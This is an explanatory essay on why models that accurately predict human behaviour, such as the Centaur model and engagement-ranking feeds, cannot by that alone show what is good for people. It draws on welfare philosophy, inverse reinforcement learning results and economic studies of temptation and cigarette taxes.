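# Validating models of human behaviour against welfare outcomes

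## Predicting behaviour and measuring welfare

A behavioural model is fitted to predict what people do. Most social media feeds use one to estimate how likely a user is to click on, comment on or keep watching each post the platform could show, and they put the posts with the highest scores at the top. Suppose that one evening a user clicks on nearly everything the model predicted she would, stays for three hours, and the next morning wishes she had gone to bed. The model predicted her behaviour well, but there are formal reasons why the record of her clicks alone cannot establish whether it was good for her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her.

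The recommender systems of the 1990s asked people for ratings, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a workshop with platform staff and researchers. GroupLens collected single-keystroke ratings of posts on the discussion forum Usenet, and Netflix later collected stars. Few people will rate everything they read or watch, so designers turned to signals they could collect without asking. Some early news recommenders counted an article as valuable to the user if the user clicked on its headline, a measure that also counts clickbait, which people click on but don't find valuable. Models that try to infer a person's goals from behaviour have a related difficulty, because many of them assume that people choose optimally apart from random slips. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a model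 may infer that a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit truly prefers to smoke.

### How a behavioural model earns its score

The usual test of a behavioural model is to fit it on part of the data and measure how well it predicts the rest. Centaur is a large recent model tested this way. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They built it by fine-tuning (further training) Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. In these experiments, 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices in tasks such as gambling games, memory tests and category learning. Each transcript describes in words what one participant read and did in a session, trial by trial. Training counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict their choices and not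 the wording of the instructions.

The researchers trained on 90% of the participants in each experiment and held out the other 10%. For every choice by a held-out participant, the model takes in the transcript up to that point and gives a probability to each possible response. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{choice}_i \mid \text{transcript before choice}_i)$$

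Lower scores are better, and a coin toss between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the fine-tuning 0.58, and a set of specialised cognitive models 0.56. Since exp(−0.44) is about 0.64, Centaur gave the choices people made a probability of roughly 64% (as a geometric mean), against 56% for plain Llama and 57% for the cognitive models. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on whole experiments held out of training. It kept its lead over plain Llama when magic carpets replaced the spaceships of a familiar task, when a gambling game gained a third option, and on logical reasoning items like those in law school admission tests, a domain deliberately excluded from training. They also used Centaur to predict response times and brain scans.

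The score does not measure welfare. Transcripts often mention the points a participant won, but the model receives these only as input, and they carry no weight in the score. A model that confidently and correctly predicts that a participant will pick the losing slot machine scores as well as one that correctly predicts the winning pick. This is appropriate, because a good model of people has to reproduce their mistakes. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, a follow-up with data from 208,021 participants, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) call similarity to human responses "behavioral alignment" and explicitly separate it from compliance with human preferences and values.

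Researchers disagree even about what such a score shows about the mind. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the task instructions or replaced them with a misleading instruction to always answer J. Centaur did worse than with the original text but still beat the specialised models on all four tasks they tried. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, trace much of its advantage to patterns in the sequence of a person's choices. However, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and masked the content of the stimuli and feedback, leaving the choice history in place. The models lost about three quarters of what they had learned and fell below chance, so history alone cannot explain their accuracy. Da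 Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue more generally that a match in responses is weak evidence of a match in mechanism, because many different mechanisms can produce the same responses.

All of these disputes concern how people make choices. Predicting those choices better does not show whether they were good for the people who made them. Oh and Gobet suggest using models of this kind to estimate a noise ceiling, the best prediction anyone could achieve given the randomness in human responses. If a feed's model reached that ceiling, further tests on clicks could not improve its predictions, and its designers would know no more than before about whether an evening spent on the feed was good for the user.

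### Three accounts of welfare

Testing a model against welfare requires a ground truth, a measurement treated as correct for the purpose of the test. The right measurement depends on what welfare is, and philosophers disagree about that. They usually divide theories of welfare into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls this division standard but notes its problems.

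Hedonists hold that welfare consists in experience, and that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less pain it contains. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give a person the experience of writing a great novel, or of whatever else she thought most worthwhile, without her actually doing it. Many people would refuse to plug in, and take this to show that something besides experience matters. To check the feed's effect on a user's welfare, a hedonist would ask her how she felt, preferably several times during the evening and again the next day. Survey researchers call such answers subjective well-being, a category that covers a person's own reports of happiness, mood or life satisfaction. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025), written for national statistical offices, separate affect (feelings and emotional states)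 from life evaluation (such as satisfaction with one's life) and from eudaimonia (a sense of worth, meaning and purpose). Affect is the closest match to hedonism, but data on life satisfaction are easier to find. By the OECD's count, close to 90% of its member states collect life satisfaction data in national household surveys, while practice on affect still varies. But a satisfaction rating records how a person judges her life, and she can be satisfied with a life whose days are mostly unpleasant. Researchers also disagree about what the numbers on happiness scales mean.

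Desire theorists say that a person is better off when she gets what she wants, whether or not it feels good. The view owes much of its influence to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people, and turned to preferences because choices seemed to reveal them. On the crudest version, a click is already evidence of welfare. Derek Parfit challenges that version with an imagined addictive drug that is free and always available. It gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning, and anyone who abstains suffers severely. Taking it would satisfy a desire every day for life, but that seems no reason to start. Desire theorists have responded by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole and then, for people who don't know what the alternatives are like, by asking what they would want if fully informed. This refined view calls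 for measuring reflective preferences, meaning what a person would choose when informed, unhurried and free of the impulses she disowns. For example, one could ask a user at breakfast how long she wants to spend on her feed that night. Critics of reflective preferences doubt, among other things, that there is one settled answer to elicit.

Some people think a fully informed desire can still be a desire for a poor life. A common example is a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. If her life still seems to be going badly, a natural alternative is an objective list theory, which holds that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Critics call this élitist. One reply is a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit people only when they also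 bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. A list theorist would look for outcomes that others can check, such as whether a patient recovered or a pupil learned to read. Health tends to have the best records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that health may be part of well-being but is not plausibly all of it. A gain in health is therefore good evidence about one component of welfare, but treating it as a measure of overall welfare needs further argument.

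The choice between these measurements can determine whether the evening counts as a gain or a loss. If the three hours were fun and the regret mild, mood reports may show a gain. Her answer at breakfast, had she given one, might show a loss, and so might a record of her sleep, even if she never regretted anything. Regret is also hard to interpret. Lyngs and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional meeting where the executives of a technology company look for a new metric. One proposes engagement (recorded use of a platform, such as clicks and time spent), corrected by occasionally asking users whether they are doing what they most want to be doing. A colleague would rather minimise the regret people feel when they look back on their activity. The company's ethicist doubts this, since somebody who regrets one life might have regretted the alternative even more, and she would draw on expert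 knowledge of what makes lives go well. Her opponent finds that patronising. The dialogue gives no evidence of how often real users regret their time online, but it shows that an engineer who picks a metric takes a side in the philosophical argument, even if they don't realise it.

### Behavioural, welfare and circular validation

*Behavioural validation* means testing a model on held-out examples of the behaviour it was trained to predict. Testing Centaur on held-out participants is a clear example. *Welfare validation* means testing a model's implications about what is good for people against evidence of how they fare. For the feed, the claim to test might be that people who see the top-ranked posts end up better off than people who see a different selection. The evidence could be their moods, their considered choices or their health.

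Any such test is only as good as the *construct validity* of its measure, the degree to which the measure captures the concept it is named after. The survey question "Was this post worth your time?" has high construct validity for welfare if the answers rise and fall with how people are doing, and low construct validity if they mostly reflect how funny the post was. To find out, researchers have to check whether the answers agree with other measures of welfare, and whether they differ from clicks in cases where welfare and clicks plausibly differ.

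If the people running the test instead favour a measure because it agrees with clicks, the result is *circular validation*, which means testing a welfare claim against a measure that somebody chose, built or accepted because it matches the behaviour in question. The following invented example has four steps.

1. A company trains a model on clicks.
2. Its survey team tries out several questions about whether posts are good for users, keeps the one whose answers correlate with clicks, and drops the others as noisy.
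3. The model turns out to predict answers to the surviving question.
4. The company announces that the model is good for users.

Each step can look like ordinary good practice, yet the third was never much of a test. Let *a* be the correlation between the model's predictions and clicks, and *b* the correlation between clicks and the survey answers. The correlation between the model and the survey answers then cannot be lower than

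$$ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.7, this floor is about 0.13, so the result must be positive in any data where those two correlations hold. If the model is related to the answers only through clicks, the expected correlation is *ab*, or 0.56, which would look impressive. The calculation doesn't include welfare, so the four steps would give the same result whether welfare rose with clicks, fell with them or was unrelated to them.

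Parts of this sequence are common practice. Partnership on AI reports that Facebook asks users whether particular posts are "worth your time" and that YouTube asks how satisfied they are with recommendations. Platforms usually train a model to predict the answers, then add these predictions to the ranking formula alongside predicted clicks and likes. None of that is circular in itself, and a survey can add information that clicks lack. A correlation with clicks doesn't disqualify a question either, since people do click on some things that are good for them. The reasoning becomes circular at the second step, when the team trusts the question because its answers agree with clicks. To avoid this, the team would have to choose the question on other grounds and keep it even when the answers count against the model.

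### Randomised trials and effect sizes

Even an independent measure of well-being doesn't show what caused a change. Partnership on AI describes a procedure that an engineering standard for AI systems recommends. The procedure is to measure users' well-being before and after a product change and compare the difference with that in a control group of non-users. This is better than a before-and-after comparison alone, but non-users have chosen not to use the product and may differ from users in age, mood or free time, any of which could produce a gap between the groups.

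A randomised trial removes that problem by assigning people to groups at random. Researchers might give half of a group of volunteers a new feed and the other half the old one, so that the two halves are alike on average at the start. If their moods later differ by more than luck would explain, the feed is the likely cause. But researchers still have to choose an outcome that measures welfare. If a platform randomly assigns users to two feeds and counts clicks, the trial may be sound, but it measures the effect on behaviour rather than welfare.

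Studies use different scales, so researchers often report an effect size in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. If life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 has an SD of 2, a feed that lifts the average from 7.0 to 7.2 has an effect of 0.1 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

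## Why accurate prediction of behaviour does not reveal welfare

Even a very accurate model of behaviour does not remove the need to measure welfare separately. Skipping those measurements would be convenient, because surveys and randomised trials cost money, while platforms routinely collect records of behaviour. A small example shows why accurate prediction is not enough.

### Two models of the same snack

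Suppose a canteen offers a customer crisps or fruit every day, and she picks crisps 80% of the time. Let *w* be the welfare she gets from crisps minus the welfare she gets from fruit. Let *t* be the pull of temptation, which makes her more likely to take the crisps without making her any better off. A logistic choice model, a standard tool for this kind of data, gives

$$P(\text{crisps}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w+t)}}$$

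She picks crisps four times as often as fruit, so the model fits best when *w* + *t* = ln 4, or about 1.386. Here are two ways to reach that total:

- Model A sets *t* = 0 and *w* = +1.386. Crisps are better for her, and that is why she eats them.
- Model B sets *t* = 2.386 and *w* = −1. Crisps are worse for her, and she eats them because they tempt her.

Over 100 days with 80 bags of crisps, both models have a log-likelihood of about −50.0, or a negative log-likelihood of 0.50 per choice, the measure on which Centaur scored 0.44. They would also fit equally well over a million days, and on any held-out days. More data of this kind gives a better estimate of *w* + *t*, but no information about how to divide the total between *w* and *t*. A canteen manager who wants the best for her should stock more crisps if model A is right and fewer if model B is.

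To tell the two models apart, the manager could look at a second setting. Suppose customers can also order lunch a day ahead, and temptation has no effect that far in advance. Then *t* falls to 0 and *w* stays the same. Model A still predicts crisps 80% of the time, while model B predicts 27%. If the customer orders crisps on about 27% of days, model A is wrong.

This conclusion depends on an *ancillary assumption*, one that links behaviour to welfare and that nobody can test on the behaviour alone. Here, the assumption is that she feels no temptation when ordering a day ahead. Without it, a third model fits both settings. Model C keeps *w* = +1.386 and has no temptation at the counter, but adds a pull of −2.386 to advance orders, because she likes to feel disciplined when she fills in the form. It also predicts 80% at the counter and 27% in advance, but implies that crisps are good for her.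 Adding more settings doesn't solve this, because each adds one percentage and one unknown pull. The modeller has to fix the value of at least one pull on other grounds.

Kőszegi and Rabin's *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* describes an experiment that used real money to measure what long-time heroin addicts would pay for a future dose of buprenorphine, a heroin substitute. Addicts who were satiated at the time paid significantly less than those who were deprived, although the dose and the future situation were the same. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that people underestimate cravings they aren't currently feeling. If so, the addicts who chose while calm made the mistake, and people don't always judge better from a distance. But the prices alone would also fit the opposite view, that deprived addicts overestimate how much they will want the dose. Economists similarly disagree about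 whether smokers are carrying out a rational plan or breaking their own resolutions.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

The trouble isn't peculiar to logistic models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. They describe a person with three objects. Her *policy* π is what she does in every possible situation. Her *reward function* R assigns a number to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. Her *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all her rationality, biases and bad habits. Her behaviour is her planner applied to her reward:

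$$p(R) = \pi$$

The observer sees only π and wants to know R. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows π perfectly, including what the person would do at the counter, a day ahead and in any other setting. Watching her further would therefore teach the observer nothing new.

Even so, every reward function is compatible with her behaviour. Let p be the planner that ignores its input and always produces π. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever an assistant does on her behalf, some reward function that her behaviour can't rule out would make its shortfall at least half as bad as the worst possible shortfall.

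Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, so it is natural to try that here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then construct three pairs of planner and reward that fit any policy and are obviously wrong as accounts of a person:

- An indifferent planner with zero reward. She wants nothing, and just does what she does.
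- A greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for everything else. She wants exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake.
- An anti-greedy planner, which always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward function multiplied by −1. She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

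These pairs are all very simple. Any pair that fits has to generate the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own program. Each of the three comes close to that minimum because it adds only a few short instructions to the policy, such as "take the maximum". A sensible account of a person needs a longer program. For example, people will pay more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would have to include the size of this bias for each product, and the sizes of many other biases too.

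Excluding the three silly pairs still leaves a problem. For any sensible pair (p, R), we can define a new planner −p, which treats any reward function as if it were its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) produces exactly the same behaviour. It adds only a couple of minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish someone who wants to be healthy and is fairly good at it from someone who wants to be ill and is very bad at it.

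Some of this is less certain than the one-line proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language to make the sensible pair the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language the extra instructions are short. They conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than the silly ones, and support this with examples and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument from minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

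A more practical objection is that nobody believes that anyone always chooses what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree. On this view, they can do so because they share *normative assumptions* about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. The theorem shows that observation can't supply these assumptions, but not how many an observer needs. A few mild ones might be enough.

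The positive results that Armstrong and Mindermann review all start from assumptions of this kind. Some researchers assume that the planner comes from a short list, which lets them infer preferences together with a particular bias, such as putting too much weight on the present. A 2019 conference submission uses a more flexible algorithm, which starts with a planner that is rational apart from random noise and adapts it to fit systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this promising. But restricting the planner is a more elaborate version of setting *t* to 0 for advance orders. If the restriction is wrong, the inferred reward may be wrong too, even if the model fits behaviour well.

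Evidence from inside a person's head might help, as a poker game illustrates. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confident play that he has her beaten. These opposite goals both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, one could read her code to see whether she calls when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But the reader would have to trust that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability. With a human brain, somebody would first have to work out which activity represents what.

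### When longer sessions mean happier users

The makers of a social media feed have the crisps problem on a much larger scale. They can measure how long people stay, but they can't directly measure what people get out of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a user as two decision-makers. System 1 reacts on impulse to the current post. System 2 thinks ahead, and Kleinberg and colleagues treat its preferences as the user's real ones. They also assume the people running the platform want only to make users happy, so any failure in the model comes from misreading behaviour and not from greed.

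The user sees one post after another. While she is interested, each post has an average value of *v* to system 2, but takes time she could have spent on something else worth *W*. After each post she stays interested with probability *q*, called the *span* of the content. Once she loses interest, further posts give her nothing and still take up time worth *W*. Each post also has a probability *p*, called *moreishness* by analogy with snacks, of hooking system 1, in which case she moves on to the next post without deciding to. Otherwise system 2 takes over, and she leaves if she has lost interest.

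A session therefore has an interested phase, which lasts 1/(1−*q*) posts on average, and a hooked phase, which lasts *p*/(1−*p*). Adding them gives the expected session length *T* and the expected net value to the user *S*:

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If *E[S]* would be negative, she doesn't open it and both quantities are 0. The table shows what the formulas give for four invented feeds with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

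| Feed | *p* | *q* | Posts per visit | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 5/6 | 0.80 | 10 | 5 |
| Extremely moreish | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A longer span and greater moreishness each double the session from 5 posts to 10, but the longer span doubles the session's value to the user while the greater moreishness halves that value. A platform that looks only at average session length would rate the two changes equally. If it kept making the feed more moreish, engagement would climb steadily until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with going cold turkey, and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

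Recording every session wouldn't solve the problem. The length of a session depends on the sum of the lengths of its two phases, so swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. A feed with *q* = 0.75 and *p* = 0.5 averages 5 posts and is worth 7 to the user. With the values swapped, it still averages 5 posts but is worth only 1. As with models A and B, no amount of data about session lengths could distinguish the two feeds.

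Engagement can still be a good guide to welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a platform that maximises engagement comes close to maximising the user's net value when none of its content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value per post. They also prove that the most engaging content can differ from the best content only by being more moreish or by having a longer span but less value per post. The second difference can arise without any lapse of self-control, as when a user watches a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If moreish posts are also more enjoyable, making the feed more moreish can raise both engagement and welfare up to a point, after which the two diverge.

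Other behaviour can help a platform work out which situation it is in. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, moreishness is a likely cause. If many users leave as soon as the feed suggests a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. But as Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge, these inferences depend on the designer's intuition about what a break does to people. A user might instead leave because the break annoyed her.

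The model assumes that system 2 forecasts accurately. A user opens the app only when she expects to gain, and her expectations are right, so no user loses out on average. The model therefore cannot represent someone who keeps returning to a feed that leaves her worse off, unless she comes across its posts on another site without choosing to visit. If users forecast badly, a platform could increase moreishness past the point where they ought to quit, and falling visitor numbers would no longer be a reliable sign of harm. The model also assumes that welfare is what system 2 wants, but some researchers doubt that people have a hidden true preference at all.

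### The inversion problem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan later made the argument more broadly with the economist Jens Ludwig in *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023). They define an inversion problem as any task where the goal concerns a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered opinion, but the data record only behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander wants to know what is around her, but she can measure only the time sound takes to return. She can convert this into distances because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. Inferring mental states from behaviour would similarly require knowing how mental states produce it.

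Their main example is a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more. The manufacturer sells it like any other appliance, so it wants only a happy customer. The pantry reliably restocks staples such as milk. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and has been limiting how many she eats by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry records that they disappear quickly, so it gradually switches to large bags and then orders more of those. She wanted it to learn what she would like to eat, but it has learned what she will eat. If it predicted her eating even more accurately, she might end up with even more Doritos.

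Models of expert judgement have the same problem. To automate the reading of X-rays, developers usually train a model on radiologists' diagnoses and test it on further diagnoses. But radiologists get tired, and some studies suggest that their errors are as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model that predicted every diagnosis perfectly would reproduce the errors caused by fatigue. As far as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues know, the algorithms that automate medical judgements make no allowance for fatigue, and their developers typically don't record how long the doctor had been working. Unlike in the pantry example, though, developers can sometimes train on patients' outcomes instead of doctors' judgements, because whether a bone is broken doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. It is much less clear what developers could use instead of behaviour to measure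 how many Doritos somebody really wants.

The pantry example is hypothetical, but *The Inversion Problem* also draws on an audit of Facebook by two of its authors and colleagues. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even after the researchers controlled for how interested the user was in the content. In India, it did the same to Muslim friends' posts in Hindu users' feeds. Yet when the researchers asked people how much they wanted to see the posts, they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where users choose more deliberately, didn't show the same pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase bias in a laboratory version of the task. These two results make it less likely that people were just shading their answers to look fair. Together, the findings are reasonable evidence that quick choices differ from considered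 ones, but they don't show whether users would be better off with a feed based on their considered choices.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues suggest using this difference to correct the data. Clicking is more automatic than reading to the end or writing a comment, so designers could measure how bias falls as behaviour becomes more deliberate, then extrapolate to fully deliberate behaviour. They acknowledge that nobody has yet built the tools, and that the extrapolation needs a mathematical model of automatic behaviour because the bias might fall at a different rate outside the range of the data. Even a partial correction could help, and they cite search engines that allow for people's habit of clicking whatever is at the top.

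The sonar comparison also has a weakness. Engineers can test sonar on objects at known distances, but testing a formula that turns clicks into welfare would require people whose welfare was already known from a measure other than clicks.

### Economists on choice and welfare

The arguments so far rely on impulses, fatigue or bias. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows that the problem would remain even if everyone were perfectly rational, because people may care about which options they had as well as which one they took. A rational person picks the option that makes her happiest from the menu of options she has. If the same large amount were added to her happiness from every option on one menu, she would still make the same choice from it, but it would become the menu that makes her happiest. Any pattern of choices is therefore compatible with any menu being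 the best one for her.

Their extreme example is someone who would be happiest if an early, painful death were her only option, but who picks cake whenever it is available. Common sense rules this out, but it helps less with a person who always shares money when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or share only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had given her the opportunity. Asking her to choose between a menu with sharing and a menu without it doesn't show which is true, because picking the menu without it is itself a refusal to share.

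Economists traditionally avoid the problem by assuming that the other options on a menu don't affect how happy a person is with her choice. Kőszegi and Rabin think this is often close enough to the truth, and they call inference from choices, with sensible supporting assumptions, the best scientific approach to well-being so far. But they give a case where the assumption may fail. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each, which suggests that they don't mind getting less than the other person. In a survey about settling disputes, however, people expected to be less satisfied when the other side got more. They may dislike getting less than others but dislike hurting them even more. The survey answers were hypothetical, so they don't prove this, but the choices can't rule it out.

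Kőszegi and Rabin also show that, with one good assumption, an observer can use a person's choices to infer both her mistaken beliefs and her preferences. Suppose a coin has come up heads three times, and a woman chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails, she does the reverse. If a dollar is worth the same to her however the coin lands, she must believe that a run of one side makes the other more likely, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. Now suppose that after three heads she prefers 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is in effect choosing 4 oranges over 5 apples, so she probably likes oranges more. An observer who assumed that she understood coins would struggle to explain this choice.

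A determined defender of rationality could say that a gambler who bets on tails after three heads enjoys making that bet. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that such a theory can always match the behaviour. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because that explanation is psychologically realistic and predicts what she will do in new situations. These are good reasons, but they come from psychology and scientific practice as well as from her bets.

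Other economists avoid guessing why a person made a choice. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. This criterion never contradicts the person's choices, but it often leaves options unranked. It does not rank crisps against fruit if the canteen customer picks crisps at the counter but fruit when choosing a day ahead. Taken literally, it also does not rank them for someone who, at the counter, picks crisps on 80% of days and fruit on the rest.

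Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard suspect choices, such as those people make when somebody has confused or manipulated them. But it is hard to decide which choices are suspect. Some would discard the choice at the counter, because temptation distorts it. Others would discard the advance order, because people can only appreciate a pleasure properly when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice can't settle this, and recommend keeping both choices and accepting the ambiguity. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, proposes relying on the choice that the person herself later confirms. In his example, Norah looks back a week later and says she would want to choose the Snickers over the apple. This at least lets her decide, but it assumes that she judges better a week later.

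Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object that economics should not concern itself with welfare beyond choice. If "better off" just means "would choose", models A and B have the same implications for welfare, since they predict the same choices. That position is consistent for an economist who only wants to predict demand, but harder to maintain for anyone who wants to say what is good for people. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that Gul and Pesendorfer's own 2001 model of temptation assumes that a person who chooses to have both sweets and an apple available can't be better off with only the apple. But she might be happier without the sweets and still never remove them, because that would mean admitting she was too weak to resist.

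Kőszegi and Rabin also answer economists who would drop the subject of welfare. They don't think it is modest for economists to keep teaching millions of students that interfering with free exchange can make people worse off, while refusing to ask whether people sometimes choose badly. An economist who took Gul and Pesendorfer's restriction seriously could still teach this lesson, but only as a claim about what people would choose.

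## Cigarette taxes and the happiness of smokers

Cigarettes are a real example of the problem with the canteen's crisps. Economists broadly agree that smokers buy fewer cigarettes when the price rises, but disagree about whether those who cut down are better off. Two well-known models of addiction predict the fall in smoking, but one implies that a cigarette tax harms smokers and the other that it can help them. Gruber and Mullainathan (2002) tried to decide between the models in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* by checking whether smokers report being happier when taxes go up. They knew of no earlier attempt to use happiness data in this way.

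### Two smokers and one tax

The older model is *rational addiction*, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988. Each cigarette adds to a smoker's stock of addiction. A larger stock makes her life worse on average, but makes the next cigarette more appealing. She foresees all of this and smokes because she judges that the pleasure outweighs the later harm. She discounts the future *exponentially*, so welfare *k* periods from now counts δ^*k* times as much as welfare today, where δ is a little below 1. Each period counts δ times as much as the one before, whether the two are days or decades away. A plan that looks best today therefore still looks best when the time comes to carry it out.

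Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept the addiction stock and changed the discounting. Their smoker uses *quasi-hyperbolic* or beta-delta discounting, which multiplies all future welfare by an extra factor β, also below 1. The weights on today and the following periods are:

$$\text{exponential: } 1,\ \delta,\ \delta^2,\ \delta^3, \ldots \qquad \text{quasi-hyperbolic: } 1,\ \beta\delta,\ \beta\delta^2,\ \beta\delta^3, \ldots$$

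This smoker is patient when he compares next month with the month after, but impatient when he compares today with tomorrow. Economists call his preferences time-inconsistent, since they can change just because time passes.

Suppose a cigarette gives each of two smokers 6 units of pleasure now. Smoker A will later suffer 5 units of harm and has no present bias. Smoker B will later suffer 10 units, but halves all future harm when he decides whether to smoke (β = 0.5). To keep the arithmetic simple, let δ = 1.

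| | Smoker A | Smoker B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of smoking when deciding | 6 − 5 = +1 | 6 − 5 = +1 |
| The same, with a tax of 2 | −1 (stops) | −1 (stops) |
| Long-run value of smoking, untaxed | 6 − 5 = +1 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Effect of the tax on welfare | −1 | +4 |

Nobody could tell A and B apart from their purchases alone, but the tax affects their welfare differently. It deprives A of a cigarette that was worth 1 to her, and it couldn't have helped her, because if smoking less had been better for her she would already have done it. B avoids a cigarette that would have left him worse off by 4 in the long run, and which he had wanted to avoid anyway. A day ahead, both the pleasure and the harm of tomorrow's cigarette lie in the future, so he halves both, values the cigarette at 3 − 5 = −2 and plans not to smoke. The next day only the harm lies in the future, so the cigarette is worth +1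 to him again and he smokes it.

B gains only because he stops. A tax of 0.5 would leave both of them smoking and 0.5 worse off. Gruber and Kőszegi derived a general version of this balance, which Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, set out in full. In words, when the price rises by a small amount,

$$\text{change in welfare} = -(\text{rise in price} \times \text{cigarettes still smoked}) + (\text{cigarettes avoided} \times \text{ignored cost of each})$$

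where the ignored cost is (1 − β) times the later cost. For A the second term is zero. For B it is 5 per cigarette. As the tax climbs from 0 to 1, he goes on smoking and loses 1. Any further rise makes him stop, which saves him the 5 he had been ignoring, and −1 + 5 gives the 4 in the table.

The calculation also assumes that B's long-run preferences are the ones that count, which Leicester and Levell call controversial. Judged by his preferences when he is about to smoke, the tax makes B worse off by 1, just as it does A.

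More data on smoking doesn't easily distinguish the two models. Gruber and Kőszegi found that smokers also respond to next period's price, which shows that they look ahead, but smokers look ahead in both models. Other evidence favours model B. Gruber and Mullainathan report that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. Some smokers bet with friends that they will quit, or announce it so that failing will be embarrassing, and a smoker in model A would have no reason to do either. Among high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. However, people may tell interviewers they want to quit when they don't, because it is the respectable answer.

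The best cigarette tax depends heavily on the choice of model. If smokers are like A, the only reason to tax cigarettes is the harm they do to others, and by most estimates that harm is well below the taxes American smokers already paid in 2002. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that a pack does more than $35 of damage to the smoker through earlier death alone. Even with modest present bias, the optimal tax in their model is well over $1 a pack on top of any charge for harm to others.

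### Happiness surveys in the United States and Canada

Gruber and Mullainathan used the General Social Surveys of the United States and Canada. Respondents to the American survey say whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy" these days. Between 1973 and 1998, 12% of the 36,421 respondents chose "not too happy". The Canadian survey used slightly different wording, and only 5% of its 100,663 respondents between 1985 and 1998 said they were unhappy. States and provinces changed their cigarette taxes at different times and by different amounts, so the researchers could compare places where taxes had risen with places where they had not.

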